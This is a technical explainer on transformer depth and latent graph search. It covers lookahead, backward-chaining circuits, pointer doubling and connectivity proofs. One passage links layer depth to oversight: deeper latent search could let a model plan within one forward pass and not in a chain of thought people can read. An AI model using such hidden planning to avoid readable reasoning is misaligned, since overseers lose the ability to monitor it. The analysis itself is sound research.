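# How many transformer layers are needed to look ahead and find a path

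## What it means for a transformer to look ahead

Almost every large language model is a transformer, a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, numbers) and predicts the next one. To make one prediction, it runs the sequence once through a stack of layers, from first to last. This is called a *forward pass*. The model then adds the new token to the end of its input and starts again from the first layer, so each token in its answer gets only one forward pass. The number of layers stays the same however hard the next token is to predict.

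Sometimes the right next token depends on something several steps ahead. For example, choosing the correct turn at a fork in a maze requires tracing where the corridors lead. A transformer that must give the turn as its next token has to do this tracing *latently*, meaning within one forward pass and without writing out intermediate steps. The number of layers limits how far it can trace. Researchers study this limit on graphs, where they can set the exact distance to the goal.

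### What a layer does

The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and then keeps one vector at each position in the sequence. The vector's length is the network's *width*, which was 512 in the original 2017 transformer and can reach tens of thousands in large models. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the vector's passage through the layers as a stream. Every component of every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. Because outputs are added and don't overwrite the stream, a result from layer 3 is still available to layer 20 unless a layer in between removes it.

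Each layer has two main components. The first, *attention*, moves information between positions. Every position produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The network compares a position's query with the keys of the positions it can read from, turns the match scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values. If one key matches far better than the rest, the result is close to a copy of that position's value. This is useful for graph search because attention can then find where vertex 9 occurs and fetch what is next to it. Layers usually run several such lookups in parallel, each in its own *attention head*.

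The other component is a small feedforward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately. It can combine the information that the attention heads have brought to a position, but it cannot move information between positions.

### Which steps can share a layer

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, treat a layer as a single sum:

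$$V_{\text{after}} = V_{\text{before}} + A_1(V_{\text{before}}) + \dots + A_H(V_{\text{before}})$$

Here $V_{\text{before}}$ holds the vectors at all positions when the layer begins, $V_{\text{after}}$ holds them when it finishes, and $A_1$ to $A_H$ are the layer's attention heads. The functions that compute queries, keys and values include the feedforward work. Every head takes $V_{\text{before}}$ as input and cannot use what the other heads are computing, so two lookups can share a layer if neither needs the other's result. For example, a layer can find the vertex before 9 and the vertex before 15 at once, in two heads or at two positions.

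Finding the vertex two steps before 9 takes two lookups. The query for the second has to contain the answer to the first, and that answer enters the residual stream only when the layer has finished, so the second lookup has to happen in a later layer.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a small instance of this in networks simple enough to analyze by hand. *Induction heads* continue a repeated pattern by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying whatever followed it. They developed only in networks with at least two attention layers, because each position starts with only its own token. A head in an earlier layer must first write onto each position which token came before it, and only then can a later head search for a position that follows an earlier occurrence of the current token.

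A transformer meets the same obstacle in following a single edge of a graph when the prompt gives the edge as two separate tokens. Ma and Sojoudi (2026) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that a one-layer transformer can find the vertex at the end of an edge only if its size (heads times width times bits of precision) grows in proportion to the number of edges. On a dense graph with $N$ vertices, that means a size on the order of $N^2$. With two layers, a size of order $N \log N$ is enough even to choose every move of a depth-first search, which follows one branch until it fails and then backs up. The first layer only copies each token's predecessor, so that the position holding the end of an edge also holds its beginning. On a sparse graph, with about as many edges as vertices, the lower bound is only of order $N$ and so is no real obstacle.

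That result shows that extra width can substitute for depth. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, borrow the notion of *circuit depth* from complexity theory. Circuit depth is the length of the longest chain of simple operations in which each must wait for the one before, when any number of operations can run in parallel. The total number of operations must also be capped, because a giant table of every possible input and its answer could compute anything without any reasoning steps. A similar problem arises with transformers. Sanford and colleagues point out that a network as wide as its input is long could gather the whole input into one vector and compute the answer there, assuming, as they do, that the feedforward step can compute any function. Depth bounds therefore apply to networks of limited width, and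 each bound should state the width it assumes.

Real transformers have from about 12 layers to 96 or more, according to Jurafsky and Martin. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found that the length of the longest serial computation in a model with public weights closely tracks its layer count, and that this length has grown slowly in recent years. Some designs are not limited to a single pass through a fixed stack of layers. Looped transformers run the same layers several times, and latent-reasoning models feed vectors back into the input instead of tokens. An ordinary transformer can pass a result from its last layer to its first only by writing the result out as a token and beginning a new forward pass. It does this repeatedly when it writes a *chain of thought*, the intermediate reasoning before its answer.

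### Graphs, hops and lookahead

A graph is a set of points, called *vertices*, and a set of *edges* that each join two vertices. In a directed graph, every edge has a direction. A path is a sequence of vertices in which each one has an edge to the next, and a *hop* is a step along one edge. People also use "hop" for facts, so finding the birthplace of a book's author takes two hops, one to the author and one to the place. Vertex B is *reachable* from vertex A if there is a path from A to B. The distance between two vertices is the number of hops on the shortest path, and the *diameter* of a graph is the largest distance between any two connected vertices.

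Distance is not quite the right measure of how hard a choice is. Suppose a goal lies eight hops away, and the only wrong turn at the start is a dead end two hops long. Nobody needs to search eight hops to choose correctly, because ruling out the dead end settles it. *Lookahead* captures this. It is the number of hops that must be examined before the correct next move can be told from a wrong one. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, define it as

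$$L = \min\{\,|P|,\ \max_i |S_i|\,\}$$

where $P$ is the path from the start to the goal, the $S_i$ are the paths that leave the start and otherwise share nothing with $P$, and the bars count edges. Following $P$ to the end confirms the right move. Running every $S_i$ to its end eliminates the wrong ones, and the longest of them sets the cost. Whichever is cheaper gives the lookahead: 2 in the case of the dead end.

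The same authors show that such a problem is also a small logic problem. Suppose that mammals are warm-blooded, warm-blooded animals can shiver, mammals have fur, animals with fur shed, and birds are warm-blooded. The task is to prove that Alice, a mammal, can shiver. There are two valid first deductions, that Alice is warm-blooded and that she has fur, but only the first leads to the conclusion. Each branch runs for two hops, so the lookahead is 2.

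Saparov and colleagues drew ten million random graphs with up to 41 vertices and found that the lookahead was typically 1 or 2. Values above 6 were possible but extremely unlikely. A network trained on random graphs could score well without looking far ahead, so tests of lookahead use graphs built for the purpose.

### A star with two branches

The simplest of these is the *star graph*, in which several separate branches of equal length leave one central vertex. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, used it to study tasks in which a later token has to be planned before an earlier one. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, varied the number and length of the branches to see how many steps a model can plan.

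Take a star with two branches of 8 edges each. It has 17 vertices and 16 edges, and every edge points away from the centre. With random numbers for names, the branches might be

- 5 → 11 → 2 → 14 → 8 → 17 → 3 → 12 → 9
- 5 → 7 → 16 → 1 → 13 → 4 → 10 → 6 → 15

The start is vertex 5 and the goal is vertex 9. The model does not get the branches in this tidy form. It gets the edges as pairs, in random order, and then the start and the goal:

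```
14 8 | 4 10 | 5 7 | 17 3 | 2 14 | 6 15 | 12 9 | 1 13 |
5 11 | 3 12 | 16 1 | 10 6 | 8 17 | 7 16 | 13 4 | 11 2 |
start 5, goal 9
```

In Xu and colleagues' layout, which puts a separator after each pair, this comes to 51 tokens. The task is to output the first vertex on the way to the goal, which is 11.

The two candidates are easy to find, since 5 appears in just two pairs, with 7 and with 11. Choosing between them is hard because each has one edge coming in and one going out, each starts a branch of the same length, and neither the numbers nor the order of the pairs helps. A model that has learned only to name a neighbour of the start will be right half the time. To do better, it has to connect one of the candidates to vertex 9 through the whole branch.

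The lookahead is 8, since the right path and the wrong path both have 8 edges. The right first vertex, 11, is 7 hops back from the goal, 9, through 12, 3, 17, 8, 14 and 2. The prompt states the eighth edge, from 5 to 11, which confirms that the search has reached the right vertex. Xu and colleagues left out branches of two edges because the answer there is the vertex next to the goal, which one lookup finds.

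After the first move the rest of the path is trivial. Vertex 11 has one outgoing edge, so does 2, and so on to the end. All the difficulty sits in a single token, and the model has to produce that token before it has written anything that could help. Asking it to go step by step does not remove the problem if the steps it writes are just the moves of the path. As Saparov and colleagues note, a model that wants to avoid a wrong turn must in the worst case still search within the forward pass that picks the turn. (Writing out the search itself, dead ends included, is a different thing and does help.)

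In a standard language model, each position can read only itself and earlier positions, and here the goal comes after all the edges. The positions that hold edges can therefore read earlier edges but not the goal, so any computation that depends on the goal, vertex 9, has to happen at the last couple of positions. Saparov and colleagues removed this restriction in their main experiments by letting every position read every other.

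If each layer follows one edge, the seven hops back from 9 to 11 take about seven layers, and the depth a network needs grows in proportion to distance. If each layer can instead join two stretches of path found by earlier layers, the reach doubles with each layer, from 1 hop to 2 to 4 to 8, so three layers are enough, plus a little extra depth for reading the edge list. The two methods differ by only a few layers on a short branch, but a 96-layer network could follow fewer than a hundred hops with the first and, in theory, more hops than any prompt could contain with the second.

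Sanford and colleagues showed that depth proportional to the logarithm of a graph's diameter is enough to work out which vertices are connected, and Ma and Sojoudi have since proved that a transformer's search horizon can double with each added layer. Both results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Saparov and colleagues found small trained networks that merge stretches of path. Xu and colleagues found that much larger networks failed on fairly short paths. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, managed branches of up to seven edges, one fewer than in the star above. Not every kind of planning has a shortcut like the one for plain graphs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite planning under uncertainty, where the result of each action depends partly on chance, as a problem that complexity theorists expect no shallow circuit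 to solve.

The number of layers needed affects whether a transformer could search within a single forward pass, comparing plans against some objective before it outputs a token. If the number must grow in proportion to the path's length, a model with a hundred layers could do little of this search in one pass, and it would have to work out longer plans in its chain of thought, where people can read them. If the number only has to grow with the logarithm of the length, and training finds a method that achieves this, the model could consider far longer plans in a single pass.

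## Searching one step per layer

The most direct way for a transformer to search a graph is to follow one edge per layer. This takes one attention head per layer and enough width to hold the names of the vertices found so far. Small transformers learn this method.

### Following edges back from the goal

Layer 1 prepares the edges with the copying step that Ma and Sojoudi use. For the edge 12 → 9, the position holding 9 then stores the whole edge. The position holding 12 cannot do this because it cannot read later positions. In the same layer, the last position, where the network produces its answer, copies the goal if it does not already hold it.

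Every later layer performs one lookup at the last position. The query carries the current vertex, which in layer 2 is the goal. Each key carries the vertex where its edge ends, so the query best matches the edge that ends at the current vertex. Each value carries the vertex where its edge starts. The head copies the matched edge's start vertex to the last position, where it becomes the current vertex for the next layer.

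On the star from the previous section, with start 5, goal 9 and branches of eight edges, the search runs like this:

| Layer | Current vertex | Matching edge | Copied to the last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none yet | none | 9 (the goal) |
| 2 | 9 | 12 → 9 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 3 → 12 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 17 → 3 | 17 |
| 5 | 17 | 8 → 17 | 8 |
| 6 | 8 | 14 → 8 | 14 |
| 7 | 14 | 2 → 14 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 11 → 2 | 11 |

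The seven hops take eight layers, since layer 1 makes no hop. In general, $L$ layers make $L-1$ hops, which is enough to find the first move towards a goal $L$ edges away, or $L-1$ edges away if the chain must reach the start to confirm the answer.

The network also needs a way to stop. If the branches had only six edges, the chain would reach the right first vertex in layer 6 and the start in layer 7. The last position would then hold the whole path, and the network would have to pick out the vertex directly after the start.

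### Starting from the goal or from the start

The search could also run forward from vertex 5. The first hop finds 11 and 7, and the network has to keep track of both. The second hop finds 2 and 16, the third finds 14 and 1, and so on. A star with ten branches would require tracking ten vertices, and in a tree where every vertex has two children, the number doubles with each hop, reaching 32 after five. The network must also record which first move led to each vertex, because when it finds 9, it has to answer with 11, the first move on that path.

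All of this requires a wider network, or extra positions to spread the frontier over. It also makes the lookup harder, because a query that contains two current vertices matches two edges, and a single head then returns a blend of the two values that the network has to separate.

Searching back from the goal avoids the problem on a star or a tree. Each vertex in these graphs has at most one incoming edge, so at each step only one edge can match and the search tracks one vertex, however many branches the graph has. Researchers in symbolic AI call this *backward chaining*.

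The saving comes from the direction of the edges. If several edges lead into each vertex, the backward frontier grows too. In a tree whose edges all point towards the root, forward search rather than backward search would carry a single vertex.

### A trained network that climbs trees

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) gave the first detailed account of a trained network that searches this way in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*. They generated random 16-vertex binary trees, each with a random leaf as the goal. The prompt listed the tree's 15 edges, then the goal and the root, and the network had to output the path from root to goal one vertex at a time. The network was small, with six layers, one attention head per layer, a width of 128 and 1.2 million parameters. As in a standard language model, each position could attend only to itself and earlier positions.

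After training on 150,000 trees, the model produced the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees. Memorization cannot explain this, since there are more than $10^{19}$ ways to build and label such a tree.

To check what layer 1 does, the researchers trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a given fact from the network's vectors. They scored the probes with F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. At the position holding the end of an edge, the score for identifying the whole edge rose from 0.11 before layer 1 to 1.00 after it. At the position holding the edge's start, the score reached only 0.19. At the positions that output the path, the score for identifying the goal rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

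From layer 2 on, the heads look up the edge that ends at the current vertex and copy its starting vertex. Brinkmann and colleagues call them *deduction heads*. They are induction heads in reverse because they copy what came before the match instead of what followed it.

A probe can show that a vector contains some information, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, the researchers used *causal scrubbing*, which replaces a component's output with the output it gave on another input. If the network does backward chaining, the only thing the head in layer $\ell$ writes to the last position is the vertex $\ell-1$ edges above the goal. So they took pairs of trees that share that vertex but otherwise differ, and replaced the head's output on one tree with its output on the other. The swap should then not hurt performance. They measured how much of the network's performance remained,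 on a scale where 0% is uniform guessing and 100% is the intact network.

For paths of up to five edges, which is $L-1$ for this network, close to 100% survived. The heads in the first four layers also passed on longer paths. The heads in layers 5 and 6 failed on them, and after the swap the network made confident wrong predictions. The last two layers must therefore be doing something else on long paths.

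### Beyond the fifth edge

In a 16-vertex tree, the goal can easily be more than five edges from the root, and the network still solves nearly all such cases. It does this by running several searches in parallel. While the last position climbs from the goal, other positions climb from other vertices.

Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions *register tokens*. The network doesn't need the original tokens there, either because they are commas or because they are the starts of edges, which layer 1 has already copied elsewhere. Layer 1 assigns each register a vertex, and layers 2 to 4 climb the tree from that vertex using the same lookup. The registers come before the goal in the prompt, so information about the goal cannot reach them. Their starting vertices also depend little on the tree. For example, the register at position 36 usually starts from vertex 6, unless 6 is a leaf or has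 not yet appeared in the prompt.

Layers 5 and 6 then join the pieces. If the last position has climbed from the goal to some vertex B, and a register holds a stretch that starts at B, the last position can copy the whole stretch at once.

One of the paper's trees shows how this could work. The path from the root, 9, to the goal, 11, has nine edges, 9 → 1 → 5 → 13 → 15 → 0 → 6 → 12 → 10 → 11, and a second branch of six edges leaves the same root. The right first move is 1, eight hops back from the goal. By layer 4 the last position has climbed three edges, through 10 and 12 to 6. Suppose one register has climbed from 6 to 13 and another from 13 to 9. The last position can then add the first stretch in layer 5 and the second in layer 6, which takes it past vertex 1 to the root.

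So the three layers of climbing give three hops, and each of the two merges adds up to three more. That makes nine hops, against five without merging. In general, with $c$ layers of climbing and $m$ layers of merging after layer 1, the reach is at most

$$c\,(m+1), \qquad \text{where } c + m = L-1.$$

The largest value is about $L^2/4$. For six layers the best split is three and two, which the trained network uses. Twelve layers could cover 36 hops this way, compared with 11 by climbing alone. These figures are upper limits because they assume that a register starts exactly where the last position's stretch ends. A register that starts lower overlaps with what is already there, and one that starts on the wrong branch adds nothing. The formula also assumes that registers do not merge. If they did, the reach could grow much faster, by the doubling that the next section describes.

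Two further tests support this account. A probe read the registers' stretches from the vectors after layer 4 with an F1 score of about 0.93. Replacing the registers' contents at that point with contents from another tree had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, very little effect at five, and a large effect beyond that.

As a fallback, the heads in layers 5 and 6 read every edge except those that leave the current vertex. Each edge they read lowers the score of the vertex where it ends and raises the score of the vertex where it starts. For most inner vertices the two effects roughly cancel. The heads skip the edges that lead to the current vertex's children, so nothing lowers the children's scores, and any child with outgoing edges still has its score raised. This favours children that are not leaves, so the network avoids stepping straight into a dead end. It would not help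 on the running star, since 11 and 7 both have an outgoing edge and would get the same boost.

It helps a good deal on these trees, though, which affects how to interpret the 99.7%. A path of $d$ edges uses $d+1$ of the 16 vertices, leaving at most $15-d$ for any wrong branch. By the definition of lookahead in the previous section, the first move never requires a lookahead of more than 7. (The running star, with its lookahead of 8, would need a 17th vertex.) When the path is very long, the wrong branches must be very short, and checking the leaves is often enough. The result is good evidence for backward chaining and merging, but it doesn't show whether the model can handle longer lookahead.

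The result may also not generalize because the researchers took apart just one network, which had a single head per layer. *Finding backward chaining circuits in transformers*, their own summary of the work, says this bottleneck probably forces a network to learn mechanisms that are easier to interpret. The researchers also trained six-layer networks with four heads per layer to find paths in general directed graphs. Those networks succeeded, but they had too many interacting parts for the researchers to work out by hand.

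The order of the edges also affects which positions the network can use. The network trained on shuffled lists, but the analysis covers only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root. In that order, the edges above a vertex come later in the prompt, where the vertex's position cannot attend to them, so only some late positions can serve as registers. When the order is reversed, the network climbs the tree from all 15 positions that hold the end of an edge.

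### When attention can only follow edges

Brinkmann's network searched more than one hop per layer by reading positions far away in the tree. *Graph neural networks* in their common *message-passing* form cannot do this. They keep one vector per vertex, and in each layer a vertex reads only its direct neighbours, so after $\ell$ layers its vector depends only on vertices within $\ell$ hops.

A message-passing network has a strict limit on how far it can look ahead. Suppose it must choose the next vertex from vertex 5 of the star, with the goal marked at vertex 9. Moving the mark to vertex 15, at the end of the other branch, changes the correct choice from 11 to 7. Vertices 9 and 15 are both eight hops from vertex 5, so vertex 5 has the same vector in both cases for the first seven layers. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) calls this *under-reaching* and points out that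 even infinite width cannot fix it.

In return, the network's structure matches a classical algorithm. The Bellman-Ford method finds shortest distances from a source by repeating one update,

$$d_v^{(k)} = \min_{u}\left(d_u^{(k-1)} + w_{uv}\right),$$

where $u$ runs over $v$ and its neighbours, $w_{uv}$ is the length of the edge between them (zero for $v$ itself), and $d_v^{(k)}$ is the best distance using at most $k$ edges. Each update can be one layer. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, proved that a message-passing network that comes close to the minimum of a certain training loss on a few small graphs must carry out $K$ of these updates. It then works on graphs of any size, with an error proportional to how far it fell short of that minimum. The loss includes a penalty on the number of nonzero parameters, which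 rules out more complicated solutions. The guarantee covers $K$ updates and no more, so longer paths still need more layers.

Petersen, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2026), in *What Structural Inductive Bias Helps Transformers Reason Over Knowledge Graphs?*, built the same restriction into a transformer. Their network, RASA, keeps one vector per vertex and uses a mask that lets each vertex attend only to itself and its neighbours. They tested it on questions about films that require following up to three links in a database. On the three-hop questions, a three-layer network without the mask got 12.9% right. Adding the mask raised this to 85.4%, and also adding learned parameters for each type of link raised it to 92.6%.

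They explain the gain with a theorem, but the theorem is false and both arguments for it fail. It says that any transformer that computes reachability over $k$ hops, with $k$ growing as the input grows, needs a number of layers proportional to $k$, "even under global attention". If this were true, no transformer could do better than one hop per layer.

One attention layer can pass on a single edge but cannot join two, because it returns a weighted average of what other positions hold. This informal argument doesn't limit each later layer to one more hop, because by then the other positions hold more than single edges. In the chain A → B → C → D → E, A's vector holds B after layer 1, B's holds C, and so on. After layer 2, A's vector reaches C and C's reaches E. The mask first makes a difference in layer 3. With it, A can read only B, whose vector reaches D. Without it, A can read C directly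 and reach E, which is four hops in three layers. The gap between masked and unmasked reach widens with every later layer.

The formal proof turns reachability into a connectivity problem. It makes $k+1$ copies of the graph's vertices and has every edge lead from one copy to the next, so a path across all the copies corresponds to a path of exactly $k$ hops. It then relies on the claim, which rests on widely believed but unproven conjectures, that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve connectivity for graphs of every size. The proof concludes that the number of layers must be proportional to $k$, but this doesn't follow. The claim rules out a constant number of layers, but not a number that grows with the logarithm of $k$.

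Logarithmic depth is enough. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), a transformer with $d$ layers, some of whose heads can read the whole input, can solve connectivity on any graph with up to $2^{(d-20)/2}$ vertices. Sixty layers would cover about a million vertices, and the result also applies to the copied graph in the proof. Sanford and colleagues give a counterexample in which every position reads only backwards, as in a language model. Their transformer follows $k$ successive lookups through a sequence in $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers, so a thousand lookups take 11 layers. It has one head per layer, and its width does not grow with the length of the input.

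The experiments by Petersen and colleagues neither depend on the theorem nor support it. They used three layers and three-hop questions, so they cannot show whether a transformer can search faster than one hop per layer. The unmasked network also had no information about the graph beyond how many edges each vertex has, so extra layers would hardly have helped. Graphormer, a transformer that reads the whole graph and gets encodings of its structure, scored 93.3% on the same three-hop questions, slightly better than the masked network. The experiments do show that a network learns more easily when it is given the edges.

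Restricting attention in other ways can bring back the linear limit. Longformer, for example, is a transformer that saves computation by letting each position attend only to nearby positions and a sparse set of shared ones. Sanford and colleagues show that it needs $k$ layers for $k$ lookups unless its size grows almost in proportion to the prompt's length.

Even ordinary left-to-right attention can need one layer per step on a hard enough task. In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) studied a chain of $L$ functions in which most steps take two inputs, the previous result and a number from a query at the end of the prompt. The prompt lists the functions in reverse, starting with the one needed last. To join two steps early, a position would have to account for every possible query, and it cannot read the functions that come after it in the prompt.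 They proved that for any fixed $L$, the size of a network with $L$ layers must grow as a power of the prompt's length $n$, while a network with $L+1$ layers can be very small. If every position can read every other, about $\log L$ layers are enough.

In practice their bound is very weak. It excludes only networks of size up to $n^{2^{-4L}}$, measured as in the previous section. For two layers and a prompt of a million tokens, that is about 1.06, which is smaller than any real network. Functions with two inputs are also harder to chain than plain hops, and whether a similar bound holds for plain hops appears to be an open question, according to *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025).

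## Doubling the reach with each layer

Most of the searches in the previous section start in one place and grow by one hop per layer. Brinkmann's network reached further by running several searches at once, but joined them only in its last two layers. If the joining starts as soon as each position holds one edge, and happens at every position, the reach can double with each layer.

### Pointer doubling

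The method comes from parallel computing. Suppose a list lies scattered over many processors, one item on each, and each processor stores only a pointer to the next item. Finding the end of the list looks like a job that has to go item by item. W. Daniel Hillis and Guy Steele described a faster way in a 1986 article on programming the Connection Machine, a computer with up to 65,536 small processors. In each round, every processor follows its pointer, reads the pointer stored at the other end, and keeps that one instead of its own. A pointer that led one item ahead now leads two ahead, then four, then eight, and after ten rounds 1,024. Computer scientists call this *pointer doubling* or pointer jumping. (*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* cites the same article for a related method, which combines $n$ items in about $\log n$ rounds.)

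In a graph where each vertex has at most one incoming edge, let $p_r(v)$ be the vertex $r$ hops back from $v$. Then

$$p_{2r}(v) = p_r\big(p_r(v)\big).$$

One lookup per vertex turns pointers for $r$ hops into pointers for $2r$ hops. The lookups for different vertices do not depend on each other, so one layer can do them all.

On the star with branches of eight edges, the right branch is 5 → 11 → 2 → 14 → 8 → 17 → 3 → 12 → 9, and the network has to trace back from the goal, 9, to 11. Layer 1 does the same copying as in the one-step search, so the position for 12 → 9 stores that 12 is one hop back from 9. From layer 2 on, each layer doubles the length of the pointers at all 16 edge positions. Meanwhile, the last position, which holds the goal, looks up longer pointers in each layer.

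| Layer | Reach of the edge positions after this layer | Last position looks up | It reads | Hops back from 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hop | nothing yet | 9 (the goal) | 0 |
| 2 | 2 hops | 9 | 12, one hop further | 1 |
| 3 | 4 hops | 12 | 17, two hops further | 3 |
| 4 | 8 hops | 17 | 11, four hops further | 7 |

In layer 3, for example, the last position holds 12 and attends to the edge that ends there, 3 → 12, whose position already stores that 17 is two hops back from 12. The seven hops take four layers, compared with eight for the one-step search. $L$ layers cover $2^{L-1}-1$ hops, so a chain of 999 hops takes 11 layers this way and 1,000 layers at one hop per layer.

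Nothing at the last position indicates in advance that seven hops is the right number. Programs that use pointer doubling usually solve this by making the end of a list point to itself. Here the vertices next to the start, 11 and 7, would point to themselves, so a pointer that reaches one of them early stays there. Four layers then solve every star whose branches have up to eight edges.

Doubling takes 35 lookups to solve the star, while the one-step search takes seven. The edge positions build their pointers without using the goal, so they build them for the wrong branch too. The extra lookups add no computation in a transformer, because each layer runs at every position anyway.

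A more serious condition is that the positions must be able to read one another. In the shuffled prompt, 3 → 12 comes three edges after 12 → 9. Each position in a standard language model can read only earlier ones, so the position for 12 → 9 could not look up 3 → 12, and its pointer would stay at 12. Listing each branch from the centre outwards would avoid this problem, because every edge would come after the one it depends on.

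### The k-hop task

Sanford and colleagues proved their result on a task where reading backwards is enough. Each hop goes from a token to the latest earlier occurrence of the same token, then to the token right after it. In the string `baebcabebdea`, the first hop from the final `a` leads to the `b` after the previous `a`, and the second hop leads from that `b` to `c`. Every hop goes to an earlier position, so the positions that matter are always readable.

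Layer 1 copies each token's predecessor, layer 2 finds every position's first hop, and each later layer doubles how far the pointers reach. The network needs no extra tokens. Its width can stay constant because each vector holds only a few tokens and pointers, each stored as a number of about $\log N$ bits for a sequence of $N$ tokens.

Their theorem gives $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers for $k$ hops, which is four for seven hops and matches the star above. The proof's construction supports a slightly weaker bound of $\lceil \log_2 k \rceil + 2$ layers, which is five for seven hops and 12 rather than 11 for 999. When $k$ is not a power of two, as with $7 = 4 + 2 + 1$, each position keeps a second pointer that adds up the pieces. The proof adds each piece one layer too early, so for the jump of 4 it uses a pointer that reaches only 2. Pointers reach one hop after layer 2, and each later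 layer joins two of them, so $L$ layers cover at most $2^{L-2}$ hops. The networks they trained also managed 4 hops with four layers, 8 with five and 16 with six.

The star task needs one layer fewer than the k-hop task because its prompt gives the first hop of every vertex as an edge. In the k-hop task, the model needs a layer to find each position's first hop. In both tasks, the number of layers needed grows with the logarithm of the distance.

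### From pointers to sets

A pointer is enough only while each vertex leads to a single other vertex. In most graphs, several edges enter or leave a vertex, so a position has to store the set of all vertices within $r$ hops. The reach of these sets doubles by the same rule, because the vertices within $2r$ hops of $v$ are those within $r$ hops of any vertex already in $v$'s set.

In matrix form, let $A$ be the *adjacency matrix*, with a row and a column for every vertex. The entry $A_{ij}$ is 1 if there is an edge from $i$ to $j$ or if $i = j$, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the matrix by itself gives

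$$(A^2)_{ij} = \sum_k A_{ik}A_{kj},$$

which counts the ways to get from $i$ to $j$ in two steps, when staying put counts as a step. The entry is positive exactly when $j$ lies within two hops of $i$. Squaring the result gives four hops, then eight. No shortest path in a graph of $n$ vertices has more than $n-1$ hops, so $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ squarings settle every question of reachability. For the 17 vertices of the star that would be five, though three are enough because its longest path has eight hops.

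Attention is well suited to this because it already multiplies a matrix of weights by a matrix of values. Suppose the vector for vertex $i$ is row $i$ of $A^r$, which lists every vertex within $r$ hops. If the query contains that row and each key contains only the name of its own vertex, then $i$ matches exactly the vertices in its set. If the values are those vertices' rows of $A^r$, their sum is row $i$ of $A^{2r}$. Blending values makes a one-step forward search awkward, but here it produces the union of sets that is needed. Softmax would return an average instead of a sum, which does no harm as long as small positive entries do not get lost.

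The difficulty is storing reachability between all pairs of vertices, which takes a matrix of $n^2$ entries. Squaring that matrix in the ordinary way takes $n^3$ multiplications. Networks that search general graphs differ mainly in where they put these entries and multiplications.

### One token for every triple

The network in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* keeps its width fixed and spreads the matrix over tokens. The prompt contains the adjacency matrix as $n^2$ tokens, each 0 or 1, then $n^3$ blank padding tokens, then the start and the goal. The token for a pair $(i,j)$ stores $B_\ell(i,j)$, which is true if some path of at most $2^\ell$ hops leads from $i$ to $j$. Each padding token stands for a triple $(i,k,j)$ and stores whether $k$ works as a halfway point:

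$$C_{\ell+1}(i,k,j) = B_\ell(i,k) \wedge B_\ell(k,j)$$

$$B_{\ell+1}(i,j) = \text{true if } C_{\ell+1}(i,k,j) \text{ holds for some } k$$

Each doubling takes two layers. In the first, each triple reads its two pairs. In the second, each pair reads its $n$ triples and checks whether any of them is true. Before the doubling starts, the network uses 17 layers for preparation. Fifteen of these work out which pair or triple each position stands for by dividing position numbers and taking remainders. A final layer reads off the answer, for a total of $18 + 2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ layers.

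One advantage of this design over the others is that its weights do not depend on the size of the graph. The same two layers repeat for every doubling, so a looped transformer could run them as many times as the graph requires. The design also works on both directed and undirected graphs.

The previous section's limit for an ordinary transformer with $d$ layers, $2^{(d-20)/2}$ vertices, is 1,024 at 40 layers. (The formula rounds down. Counting the layers directly gives 2,048.) But a graph with 1,024 vertices needs $1{,}024^3$ padding tokens, about 1.07 billion, plus a million tokens for the matrix. The paper's introduction gives a limit of 2.1 billion vertices for an 80-layer model and calls this "practically unbounded", but the padding for such a graph would take about $10^{28}$ tokens. A prompt of a million tokens has room for only 99 vertices, which 32 layers can handle, so prompt length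 limits the size of the graph long before the number of layers does.

### Tripling instead of doubling

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, put the matrix into the vectors instead. They studied a simplified network for undirected graphs, which they call the *Disentangled Transformer*. It has one position per vertex, one attention head per layer and no feedforward part. The vector for vertex $i$ starts as the vertex's name followed by its row of $A$. Each layer computes

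$$\text{Attn}(H) = \tfrac{1}{n}\,\text{ReLU}\big(H W H^{\top}\big)\,H,$$

where $H$ holds the vectors of all vertices, $W$ holds the trained weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. There is no softmax. The layer appends this output to the vectors instead of adding it, so the width doubles with every layer and reaches $2^{L+1}n$ after $L$ layers.

With $L$ layers, such a network can decide connectivity on every graph with a diameter of up to $3^L$. Every weight matrix $W$ is the identity, so each layer multiplies $H$ by itself twice. Since $A$ is symmetric for an undirected graph, a part of $H$ that contains $A^r$ produces $A^r A^r A^r = A^{3r}$.

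The reach triples because the query, the key and the value each contain a set of vertices. The query lists the vertices within $r$ hops of $i$, and the key lists those within $r$ hops of $k$. They match if the sets overlap, which happens whenever $i$ and $k$ are at most $2r$ apart. The value then adds everything within $r$ hops of $k$. In pointer doubling, the key contains only the name of $k$, so it adds no distance. On the star, the vertices within one hop of 9 are 9 and 12, and those within one hop of 3 are 12, 3 and 17. Both sets contain 12, so in the first layer vertex 9 receives the set of vertex 3, which includes 17, three hops from 9. The second layer extends the reach to nine hops.

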